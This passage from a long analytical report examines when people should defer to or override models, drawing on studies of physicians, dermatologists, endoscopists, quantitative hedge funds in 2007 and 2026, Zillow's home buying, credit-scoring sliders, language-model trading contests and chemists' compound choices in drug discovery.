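*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice a faulty model after seeing many of its results. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

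In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Because of the false label, physicians treated about ten fewer of every 30 patients in the second group, and about five fewer recovered. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, but physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other.

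Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct rating as the difference the drug made to the recovery rate, which was 50 points in the first experiment and zero in the second.

| Experiment | Right answer | Rating for "high sensitivity" | Rating for "low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 50 | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Drug does nothing | 0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

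Both ratings for the "high sensitivity" group are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported that percentage, either because they read the question that way or because they forgot to compare it with the untreated patients. That could explain much of their apparent belief that a useless drug worked. It can't explain the effect of the label, which led them to rate the drug about 20 points lower in the other group, even though treated patients there recovered just as often.

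The physicians' own choices helped hide the drug's true effect. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. This is a version of the trap in de Véricourt and Gurkan's mathematical model, in which doctors' decisions determine what they can learn. But leaving more patients untreated was not enough to correct the error. Physicians in the second experiment left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and still rated a worthless drug at 47.

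Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels was reasonable at first, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had warned them that the AI was experimental. The experiments also had no group that worked without labels or with labels from a person. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among ordinary internet users when the labels were not presented as an AI's. Physicians who thought well of AI were not measurably more influenced than those who didn't, so a hospital can't protect itself by choosing sceptical doctors.

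### Dermatologists who relied on AI too little

Küper and colleagues (2025) found the opposite error in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions, showed them an AI's advice and let them change their answers. In the 1,384 cases where the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the correct answer only 139 times (10%). In the 569 cases where the reverse was true, the dermatologist kept the correct answer 487 times (86%).

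The dermatologists rarely followed the AI's bad advice, mostly because they rarely followed its advice at all. The AI helped them correct 139 wrong answers but led them to change 82 right answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. If they had accepted half of the AI's right advice, they would have corrected 692. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

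The study design probably explains part of the contrast with Dratsch's radiologists. The dermatologists gave an answer before seeing the advice, while the radiologists saw the advice with the scan, after ten correct suggestions in a row. People find it harder to abandon an answer they have given than to accept one they are offered. Making a judgement first therefore protects doctors from a model's errors, as Xu's experiments also suggested, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice. A hospital that adopts this order should check its log for both errors avoided and correct advice rejected.

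### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on a model for long enough may become worse at working without it. The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during the procedure. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648.

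The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so the patients may have differed, or something else may have changed between the seasons. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts or whether practice would reverse it.

Even if loss of skill caused the whole fall, the software could still be worth having. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomized trials in which similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If a department gains that much when the software is on and loses 6 points when it is off, it finds more adenomas overall as long as it uses the software in more than roughly 30–40% of procedures. This calculation uses gains measured at other hospitals,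 and patients examined when the software fails would still face the lower detection rate.

Later work has not settled the matter. The same review searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after routine use of AI. Meanwhile, a department could have each endoscopist do some procedures without the software every month and track the results, which would measure their unaided skill and help maintain it.

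### When to override at the bedside

Doctors have the strongest case for overriding the model when they suspect sepsis and it has not alerted. At Michigan, the first Epic model alerted for 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without. Patients with sepsis were therefore 0.81 times as likely as the rest to have no alert, so a missing alert was very weak evidence against sepsis. A doctor who put the risk at 15% before looking should have lowered it only to about 12%, still above the 10% threshold, and treated the patient.

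The second version deserves more weight. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, the absence of an alert would lower the same 15% to 7 or 8%, if the model uses evidence that the doctor hasn't already counted. The doctor would then need a further reason to treat, such as new confusion in the patient that nobody has entered in the record. But in the first hour, before the blood count is back, the doctor should ignore a low score, because Epic itself advises discarding it.

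Dismissing an alert requires a different kind of evidence. Under the 1-to-9 weighting, a doctor should dismiss one only if the evidence puts the patient's risk of sepsis below 10%, and knowing that most alerts are false isn't enough. In Michigan, where 13% of patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, a mildly reassuring examination would be sufficient. In Oregon, where 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, the doctor would need a finding at least three times as common in patients without sepsis as in those with it. If the score rose only after the doctor had ordered tests or antibiotics, the doctor shouldn't treat the rise as new evidence and should judge the patient on what prompted the orders.

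A doctor reading a scan should search the whole image before looking at the model's marks, because readers overlooked cancers that the AI left unmarked. A very experienced reader who can point to a specific abnormality has good reason to override a reassuring output. A less experienced reader who sees the same thing should ask a colleague for a second reading, ideally without telling them what the model found.

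A doctor who thinks patients' results contradict a model's classification should count the treated and untreated patients under each label rather than rely on memory, which misled most of the physicians in Vinas's experiments. If nearly everyone with one label was treated, the counts can't show whether the treatment works for them, and the doctor needs trial evidence before overriding the model for that whole group.

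## Trading, lending and pricing: what happened when firms deferred or intervened

A doctor who overrides a model usually decides about one patient. A trader can likewise refuse one order, but a trading firm can also cut the size of every position at once or switch the model off. Each action needs a different justification. A trader who refuses an order to buy a share should have information about the company that the model lacks. Even when the forecasts are good, halving every position makes sense if the model understates the risk or the firm couldn't survive a further loss. Switching the model off makes sense when its inputs or calculations are wrong.

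The cost of a mistaken override also depends on how much of the firm's trading it affects. A fund with 500 similar positions that wrongly refuses one trade gives up about 0.2% of its expected profit. If it wrongly halves every position, it gives up half its expected profit and pays to sell the shares and buy them back. A firm that wrongly switches its model off earns nothing until it switches the model back on. It can still log the orders the model would have placed and check later whether stopping was right.

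### Bad luck or a broken model

Traders largely avoid the problem of selective labels, but their results are so noisy that a good model and a useless one can perform similarly for years.

A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average yearly return divided by the standard deviation of those returns, which measures how widely they vary. A strategy that earns 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a ratio of 1. If returns in different periods are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that a strategy with ratio S loses money over T years is

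Φ(−S√T)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Period | Chance of a loss, ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 44% | 39% | 28% |
| Three months | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| One year | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| Two years | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |

A sound strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has an 82% chance of at least one losing year in ten. One in twenty such strategies would still be down after 2.7 years.

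A model that has stopped working, with an average return of zero, loses money half the time over any period. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that this has happened to a model with a past annual Sharpe ratio of 1. A losing month is only 1.3 times as likely if the model has stopped working, so by the odds rule for a single case the chance rises to 13%. A losing year would raise it from 10% to 26%. A manager who switches off such models after every losing quarter will therefore mostly switch off ones that still work.

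A very large loss is stronger evidence that something is wrong, but the forecasts may not be at fault. Rival firms build models from the same price histories and often end up holding the same shares. When one of them has to sell quickly, prices move against all of them, and a model loses money even though its forecasts are still good.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds (private funds for wealthy and institutional investors) that chose shares by computer model lost money, and some of the most consistently profitable reported losses of 5–30% for the month so far. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Such moves are so improbable under a bell curve that the bell curve must have been the wrong description.

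The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better, with equal money on each side. It profits when those differences reverse, and the equal split is meant to protect it from moves in the whole market.

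Results depend heavily on leverage, which here means the total of all bets, for and against, divided by the fund's own capital. Khandani and Lo treat 2:1 as unleveraged. They also calculate returns at 8:1, because competition had cut the strategy's average daily return from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, and a fund needed leverage of almost 8:1 to match the 1998 return.

| Day | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
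|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Many funds cut their positions during the week, either by choice or because lenders required it. The next table shows the simulated cost of those cuts as a percentage of capital at Monday's close. It adds up daily returns on positions of constant size and ignores trading costs.

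| Leverage | Loss by Thursday night | Held until Friday night | Halved on Wednesday night | Sold everything on Wednesday night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | −6.9% | −0.9% | −2.5% | −4.0% |
| 4:1 | −13.7% | −1.9% | −4.9% | −8.0% |
| 8:1 | −27.4% | −3.7% | −9.8% | −16.0% |

Timing mattered as much as leverage. At 8:1 leverage, selling everything on Monday night would have saved 3.7 points. Selling on Tuesday night would have cost about 1 point, because the later losses it avoided were slightly smaller than the Friday gain it missed. Selling on Wednesday night would have cost 12 points, and on Thursday night 24.

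Holding on was not necessarily right for every fund. A fund that started with $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions had about $73 million of capital left by Thursday night, so its leverage had risen to 11:1 even though it had bought nothing. Its lenders might not have allowed leverage that high. If it had started at 4:1, it would have lost half as much and would have been far more likely to still have the choice of holding on.

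The earlier decision threshold depends heavily on whether the fund would survive another loss. Suppose that on Thursday night a manager leveraged 8:1 expected either Friday's actual gain of 23.7 points or another loss of 11.4. Selling would forgo the gain and holding would risk the loss, so selling is better only if the chance of another loss is above 23.7/(23.7 + 11.4), or 68%. If another loss would also close the fund, and the manager counts closure as 50 more points lost, the threshold drops to 28%. Two managers with the same forecast could therefore reasonably have made opposite choices, and neither could have known how large the rebound would be.

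Khandani and Lo think the losses began when one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Other funds with similar positions then lost money, reduced those positions and pushed prices further in the same direction. The wider American market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, which suggests that investors were not selling shares in general. The sharp rebound also suggests that the prices had been temporarily wrong. In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data and found signs that the selling started in July, and that traders who normally buy when others need to sell temporarily withdrew starting on August 8.

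The explanation fits the pattern well, but Khandani and Lo stress that the evidence for it is indirect. Their simulated strategy is also designed to bet on reversals, so it probably recovered more on Friday than slower strategies did. To decide whether to sell on Wednesday night, a manager needed to know who else held the same shares and whether they had finished selling. Opacity was not the main problem, because the strategy is a one-line formula and reading it would not have answered either question.

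### How Renaissance intervened

The hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies trades using models that its staff rarely override. Its main fund, Medallion, lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, in a few days in August 2007, according to Bloomberg's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*.

Peter Brown, who later became chief executive, described the argument inside the firm in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023). Simons was frightened and wanted to cut positions sharply. The head of risk control agreed, and Robert Mercer did not object. The model was predicting larger gains than Brown had ever seen. He concluded that other funds were dumping the same shares and argued that the firm should, if anything, buy more. The other three outvoted him, but he persuaded them to cut more slowly, and prices then recovered.

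Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, also reports that Simons sold. Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019) quotes the book as saying that some people later complained that profits would have been larger if Simons hadn't overridden the system. Simons replied, "I'd make the same decision again." Bloomberg instead reports that the executives were about to sell when the market turned. Brown was in the room and Zuckerman interviewed Simons at length, so their version is more likely to be right.

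Medallion finished 2007 up 85.9%. Bloomberg's lesson, not to meddle with the models, is too simple. None of these accounts gives the amount sold, so nobody outside the firm can calculate what the intervention cost. Selling some positions also made the fund more likely to survive if Brown was wrong. Simons later told Brown that Brown had felt free to be aggressive only because he knew Simons was determined to reduce risk. Brown concluded that the firm should always keep enough in reserve to hold on through losses.

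Brown had deferred to the computer early in 2000, when the head of risk control worried about the size of the firm's positions in internet shares. Brown told him that the computer knew what it was doing. When the dotcom bubble burst in March, the firm took large losses on three consecutive days. Brown told Simons that he had failed to appreciate the risk and offered to resign, but Simons refused his resignation.

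Two later interventions had clearer grounds. In 2008, executives from a firm that held some of Renaissance's money asked for a meeting and assured Brown and Simons that it was safe. Simons reasoned that they wouldn't have come unless their firm was in real trouble, and Renaissance withdrew its money. The firm disappeared shortly afterwards. This was a good use of private information, because no trading model had the meeting request as an input. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, Renaissance's staff noticed absurd prices and long delays in the data. They could tell that the inputs were unreliable without predicting the market, so they stopped trading until the data returned to normal.

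Renaissance's stated principle is not to interfere with its model, except in rare cases when its managers think the model doesn't account for a risk. Even Simons found restraint hard with his own money. In *transcript greg zuckerman* (Ritholtz, 2019), Zuckerman recounts that Simons phoned his wealth manager during the market fall of late 2018 to ask whether he should buy protection against further losses.

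### The summer of 2026

Quantitative funds had a milder setback in 2026. CNA (2026), citing Goldman Sachs, reports that their average gain for the year fell from 14.4% on June 22 to 10.8% in early July. They lost a quarter of the year's profit, but only about 3% of their value. They lost on bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market, including American shares. Funds whose managers pick shares themselves lost 2.2% over the same period.

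Several well-known quantitative funds still finished July ahead. News Anyway (2026) gives these figures, mostly from people close to the firms.

| Fund | July | 2026 to the end of July |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Institutional Equities | +9.2% | +4.5% |
| Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha | +4.1% | +14% |
| Capital Fund Management Stratus | +1.9% | +5.4% |
| Graham Tactical Trend | +1.8% | +23.7% |
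| Two Sigma Absolute Return Enhanced | +0.6% | +9% |
| Qube Torus | −0.7% | about +18% |

The Renaissance equities fund must have been down about 4% for the year at the end of June. If its managers had then halved every position, they would have given up about 4.6 points in July. But this is a poor test of keeping positions unchanged, because the Goldman figures are an average for many funds, and the table covers only six and doesn't show how any of them did in early July or whether their managers intervened.

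Situational Awareness, a technology fund outside the quantitative group, had the month's worst reported loss, at 67%. Its leverage had reportedly reached 400%, and it had to sell most of its public shares to repay its banks. Citadel, a rival with ample capital, bought shares from it at a discount. As in 2007, heavy borrowing meant that managers could not choose when to sell.

### Unauthorized changes at Two Sigma

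Someone can also intervene by altering the model itself, which affects every later trade without appearing in any list of overrides. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case of this kind against the investment firm Two Sigma. According to the SEC's order, employees had recognized by March 2019 that weaknesses in the firm's systems left some of its models open to harmful changes, but the firm did not fix the weaknesses until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make trades for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

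The altered models' orders would have looked like any others to the traders, so a person who defers to a model in good faith may be deferring to a colleague's unrecorded judgement. This is another reason to log the model's version, and a second person should approve any change to its settings. Regulators' rules on model risk and on controls for stopping automated trading address the same weakness.

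Even a profitable unauthorized change would be a bad intervention. Without a reason given in advance to check the results against, nobody could tell whether the employee had been skilful or lucky.

### Zillow's offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018. It used software to estimate what each home would sell for, made the owner an offer, and aimed to repair and resell the home quickly. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. That November it announced it would close the home-buying business, wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

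A company that buys homes at prices set by a model can overpay even if the model is right on average, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose half of all offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If owners accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays by 3% on average for the homes it gets. Owners also know about problems that the company may not know about, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour. A company that defers to its model on every home therefore needs to offer less than the model's estimate or have someone check the homes whose owners accept.

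Zillow reportedly did the reverse. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that managers had pushed for higher offers to buy more homes and had limited pricing staff's freedom to correct the software's figures. If so, Zillow raised its offers across the board while restricting the case-by-case overrides that might have caught the worst ones. The reports don't establish that those overrides would have saved the business. Staff who knew a street well could have corrected individual prices, but they might have been no better than the model at predicting the whole market several months ahead.

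### Language models trading alone

Most large trading firms still keep a person involved when a language model could affect real trades. Public contests give some idea of what happens without that person. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, from May 2026, describes Alpha Arena, in which the startup Nof1 gave eight leading models $10,000 each to trade American technology shares in four separate two-week contests. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money.

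If each result had been an independent coin toss, the chance of six or fewer profits would have been less than three in 10,000. But the models traded the same group of shares, so a bad fortnight could have hurt most of them at once. One contest also required high leverage. The results are better evidence of poor discipline than of poor forecasting. Under the same instructions, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades, about 140 a day, while Grok 4.20 made 158 and had the best result of any model. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said the models mistimed trades, chose the wrong sizes and traded too often.

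Those faults suggest that a firm should limit the size and number of trades, which it can do in advance without judging each order. They don't show that a human trader would have been better at choosing which orders to refuse. Models did somewhat better in other contests. At least one made money in each of the 11 that the blog Flat Circle followed, though the median model was profitable in only two.

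Firms can't easily settle the question with old data, because if they ask a language model how it would have traded in March 2020, its training data may already include what happened. They need live tests, and two weeks is very short for one, since even a sound strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money in 42% of two-week periods. In May, Nof1 was preparing a second season that would give the models web search, longer reasoning and more data. The first season's results apply to the models and tools of early 2026 and could soon be out of date.

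### When lenders can adjust the score

Lending gives better evidence about individual overrides, because a lender makes thousands of similar decisions and can see whether borrowers repay. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomized experiment with 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods later. All used a credit-scoring platform whose neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. Half also received a slider for adjusting the limit and were told to use their expertise and private information.

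Lenders with the slider departed further from the model's limits than the others. They didn't lend more overall, but they made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Even so, their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers. A later summary, *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021), reports that larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders followed these adjustments.

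The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private companies that published no accounts and had no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for other customers. The rule for a single case would predict this, because a supplier who has dealt with an obscure firm for years may know things that appear in no database, but has less to add about a firm on which the model already has good data.

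When several lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more sales. The model predicted only late payment, so some of these overrides may have been sensible business decisions. The experiment covered only a few months, and lenders without the slider could still depart from the model to some extent, so it compares more discretion with less, not with none. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

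*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favorable result at a Chinese small-business lender. The company let its model decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back because a legal cap on interest rates had led the model to reject too many applicants. The officers saw the model's recommendation, interviewed the applicant for about half an hour and set the final terms.

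For loans approved in 2024, the officers' decisions were more profitable than the model's recommended terms 52% of the time. But on average they lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because the bad changes lost more money than the good ones gained. These overrides would have looked worthwhile under the break-even formula for equal costs, so a lender has to measure how much money overrides gain and lose. The study covers only approved loans and can't show whether officers were right to refuse applicants whom the model would have accepted.

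Officers' results varied widely around the average. They did better when they used facts that are hard to record in a database, such as a family's willingness to help with repayment or the story behind a lawsuit. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, had fallen behind colleagues in approvals, were working late on a Friday or faced a complicated application. In July 2024 the company started explicitly counting defaults when it assessed officers. After that, their private information became more useful and most conflicts of interest did less harm, but complexity and tiredness did more harm. A lender that wants good overrides should therefore limit officers' workloads as well as pay them for the right results.

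Complexity alone is not a reason to give a case to a person. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with car loans in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than those approved by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. This is compatible with the slider experiment if the reason a case is hard matters. People struggle when there are too many recorded facts to weigh, but can help when an important fact is missing from the record.

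Encouraging loan officers to question a model may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when urged to evaluate the model's recommendations critically. This differs from urging them to override more often, because officers who check a recommendation carefully may still accept it.

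### Analysts' forecasts as an input

A firm can use experts' knowledge without letting them make the final decision. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst from company reports, industry trends and economic data that predicted share returns better than most human analysts. The AI did best when information was plentiful and public, while people did better when they needed knowledge of a particular company or industry, as with firms in financial distress or firms whose value lay in assets such as patents and brands.

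The researchers then gave the human analysts' forecasts to the model. The combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and did better than the AI alone in most years, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). It also substantially reduced extreme errors, which matters to a fund that invests borrowed money because one very bad forecast can force it to sell.

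The study is good evidence that analysts have information the model lacks, but not that they know when to override it, because the combined model set how much weight their forecasts received. An investment firm could copy this by recording each analyst's forecast before the analyst sees the model's, then using past results to set the weights. The firm would still need a way to act on sudden, rare news, such as a chief executive's arrest an hour ago, because there would be too few past cases to set any weight.

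## Drug discovery: when chemists and companies should depart from the model's choice

If a chemist prefers a different compound from the one a model ranks first, the company can make both and test them. A lender can't both grant and refuse the same loan, and a doctor can't both treat a patient and wait. The drug company loses this advantage as a project moves towards patients, so how freely its staff should override a model depends on how soon a test will show which choice was right.

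| Decision | What overriding means | What shows who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Target (the protein a drug acts on) | Working on a different protein | Usually a trial in patients, years later |
| Ranking of compounds | Moving a compound up or down the list | A laboratory test, if someone makes the compound |
| Synthesis | Making a compound ranked low, or skipping one ranked high | A laboratory test, within weeks or months |
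| Trial | Starting, changing or stopping a trial against a forecast | The trial, if it goes ahead |

For one experiment in *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2019) ordered 589 molecules, and their supplier delivered 93% of them, typically in six weeks. A poor choice at that stage wastes one synthesis, and testing the molecule shows whether the chemist or the model was wrong. Insilico Medicine (2026) says the final-stage trial of rentosertib, its lung drug designed with AI, is due to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. A mistake at that stage wastes years and exposes patients to a drug that may not work.

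With a fixed budget, every compound a chemist adds displaces another. The chemist in the earlier example, who could afford twenty compounds, dropped the model's fourth choice because it looked unstable. Without such a reason, the chemist should drop the twentieth. Suppose the model's first choice has a 30% chance of being active and its twentieth has a 12% chance. If the chemist gives another compound a 15% chance, it should replace the twentieth, even though it looks worse than most of the list. If some compounds would be more valuable than others, the company should multiply each compound's chance of success by the value of that success, then compare the results.

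### How far chemists agree

The chemist's 15% may depend heavily on which chemist the company asks. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) describes how the drug company Pharmacia tested this in 2002. Thirteen chemists went through about 22,000 compounds, split into 11 lists, and struck out any they considered undesirable. They didn't know that each list also contained the same 250 compounds, all of which a senior chemist had already rejected.

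The chemists were not very consistent with one another. *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules based on molecular complexity* reports that only 24% of the compounds one chemist rejected were also rejected by another. How poor this agreement is depends on how many compounds each chemist rejected, since two people who each rejected a quarter of them at random would overlap about as much. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so some of the chemists may have been right.

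Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, looked for the source of such disagreements. They asked 19 chemists to pick promising starting points from about 4,000 small molecules, then trained simple models to predict each chemist's picks. The models usually needed only one or two properties, such as size or the arrangement of rings. Most chemists were fairly consistent in their choices but preferred different properties. For example, one favoured molecules with one or two separate rings, while another avoided them.

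The chemists were also often unaware of which properties had influenced them, which makes the reasons they record in the override log less reliable. A company should also group its chemists' overrides by the compounds' measured properties. This may reveal that a chemist who cites stability is really avoiding large molecules.

Chemists can also mistake unfamiliarity for a reason to reject a compound. Lowe (2015), a medicinal chemist, admits that he has probably rejected compounds just because he didn't recognize their type more often than he realizes. He points to metformin, which became one of the best-selling drugs even though it is a small, strange-looking molecule from a class that few chemists have explored.

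### Teaching a model what chemists like

The drug company Novartis has trained a model on its chemists' preferences. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) showed 35 of the company's chemists pairs of molecules and asked which they would rather follow up. Two preliminary rounds measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, so two chemists made the same choice for roughly 70% and 66% of pairs. When chemists saw a pair again, their agreement with their own earlier choice was about 0.6.

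The researchers then collected over 5,000 more choices and trained a neural network to give each molecule a score, much as chess players get ratings from their games. The scores predict a choice by the formula

chance of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. On a measure of prediction where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network's performance rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to over 0.74 with 5,000 and was still improving.

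The network learned which molecules chemists like, and nobody tested whether those molecules worked. It separated approved drugs from molecules a computer generated by combining atoms, but the drugs were also larger, which may explain part of that success. When Choung and colleagues used another program to design molecules that maximized the network's score, some were odd or chemically invalid unless the researchers stopped the search early.

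Novartis uses the score to filter long lists of compounds without anyone examining them. If another model produced the list, the filter automatically overrides that model, and the company should check this override like any other, by making a few of the compounds the filter removes.

Pooling opinions is another way to deal with inconsistent chemists. In *Harnessing medicinal chemical intuition from collective intelligence*, Gkeka, Llompart and colleagues (2024) had 92 researchers at the drug company Sanofi judge compounds anonymously. For properties such as absorption and toxicity, their combined answers were significantly better than individual ones. The combined answers also beat the team's own AI model on everything except hERG inhibition, a warning sign for heart trouble. The comparison with AI rests on only one model, but the gain from pooling is what one would expect if much of the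 disagreement among chemists is noise. A company therefore has better grounds for making a compound that a model ranks low when several chemists independently favor it than when only one does.

### Chemists against a docking score

Lyu and colleagues directly compared compounds picked by people with compounds picked by a docking program's score. Docking software fits each molecule into the three-dimensional structure of a protein in thousands of positions and calculates how well it fits. The score comes from physics rather than past outcomes, so docking is not an opaque model in this report's sense.

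The target was the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein on nerve cells, and the library held 138 million molecules. From the 1,000 top-scoring molecules, the researchers chose 124 by eye, looking for good contacts with the protein and avoiding molecules that would have to bend into a strained shape. They took another 114 from the same ranks by score alone. About 24% of each group were hits, meaning they bound to the receptor well enough to pass a set limit.

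Hits chosen by people tended to bind more tightly, with 44% effective at concentrations below one micromolar, compared with 27% of hits chosen by score. That is roughly 13 strong binders against 7, a difference that chance could produce. But the most potent compound came from a human pick, and a project may need only one excellent starting point.

The score had cut the list from 138 million molecules to 1,000 before anyone looked at one, so the result supports letting chemists choose within a shortlist more than letting them ignore it. Lyu and colleagues also tested molecules much further down the ranking. The hit rate was 22–26% among the best scores, 12% in the middle and zero near the bottom. Chemists who rearranged the top of the list therefore lost hardly any hits, but one who picked a compound from the middle would have needed evidence strong enough to double its chances of being a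 hit just to match the top.

*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports a later campaign that docked 1.7 billion molecules against a bacterial enzyme and tested 1,521 of them. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), which describes an AI agent for drug discovery, reanalyses what appear to be the same results.

| How the compound was chosen | Hits | Tested | Hit rate |
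|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 45 | 174 | 25.9% |
| Automatically | 149 | 776 | 19.2% |
| By both methods | 104 | 560 | 18.6% |

The advantage for people is of borderline statistical significance. The comparison would also be biased against the score if the automatic picks came from lower ranks, as many did in the D4 experiment. *El Agente Fármaco* warns that the apparent value of a ranking depends on the definition of a hit.

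### What learned models have added

Recent work with learned models compares people and AI at an earlier step, the design of the screening method. In *MolRSI*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to build a method of searching for antibiotics. Members of the same team had previously built one using neural networks to predict which compounds would kill bacteria and which would harm human cells. The agent had the same training data as the experts and the same library of about 12 million compounds. Of the 107 compounds its method selected, 17 (15.9%) stopped *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing at the set concentration, compared with 21 of 241 (8.7%) for the experts' method.

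A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The two campaigns also took place separately, so laboratory differences could have contributed. As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues report that the agent's model was much better than the experts' model at ranking 271 compounds from the earlier study. But if most of those compounds were selected because the experts' model scored them highly, its scores would have varied little among them, making them harder for that model to rank than for a new one.

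Both methods screened out compounds that were likely to be toxic or were too similar to known antibiotics, rather than choosing by predicted activity alone. One of the agent's two most promising hits was active against drug-resistant bacteria at a very low concentration but ranked 28th of the 107 by predicted activity, so a company that made only the top twenty would have missed it.

The experiment doesn't test whether chemists should override the agent's list. Chemists are most likely to improve it when they know something missing from the agent's data. *The Chemical Imitation Game* gives as examples whether a compound is affordable to make, how the body will break it down, whether its mechanism is plausible and whether the company could patent it. It adds that newer systems already predict some of these, so a chemist has to know which ones a particular model covers to avoid counting the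 same drawback twice.

### Dividing 100 syntheses

A company can give its chemists part of the budget to test whether departing from the model's choices improves results. Unlike the test for private information, this one doesn't need past decisions with known results, because it produces its own. Suppose the company can afford 100 compounds. It picks 60 by taking the model's highest-ranked compounds that the chemists accept. It picks another 10 at random from the high-ranked compounds that the chemists would have rejected, to check their objections. The chemists choose the other 30 from outside the model's top 100.

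| Compounds | Made | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first 30 | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Model's next 30 | 30 | 5 (17%) |
| Model's choices that chemists rejected | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Chemists' own choices | 30 | 9 (30%) |

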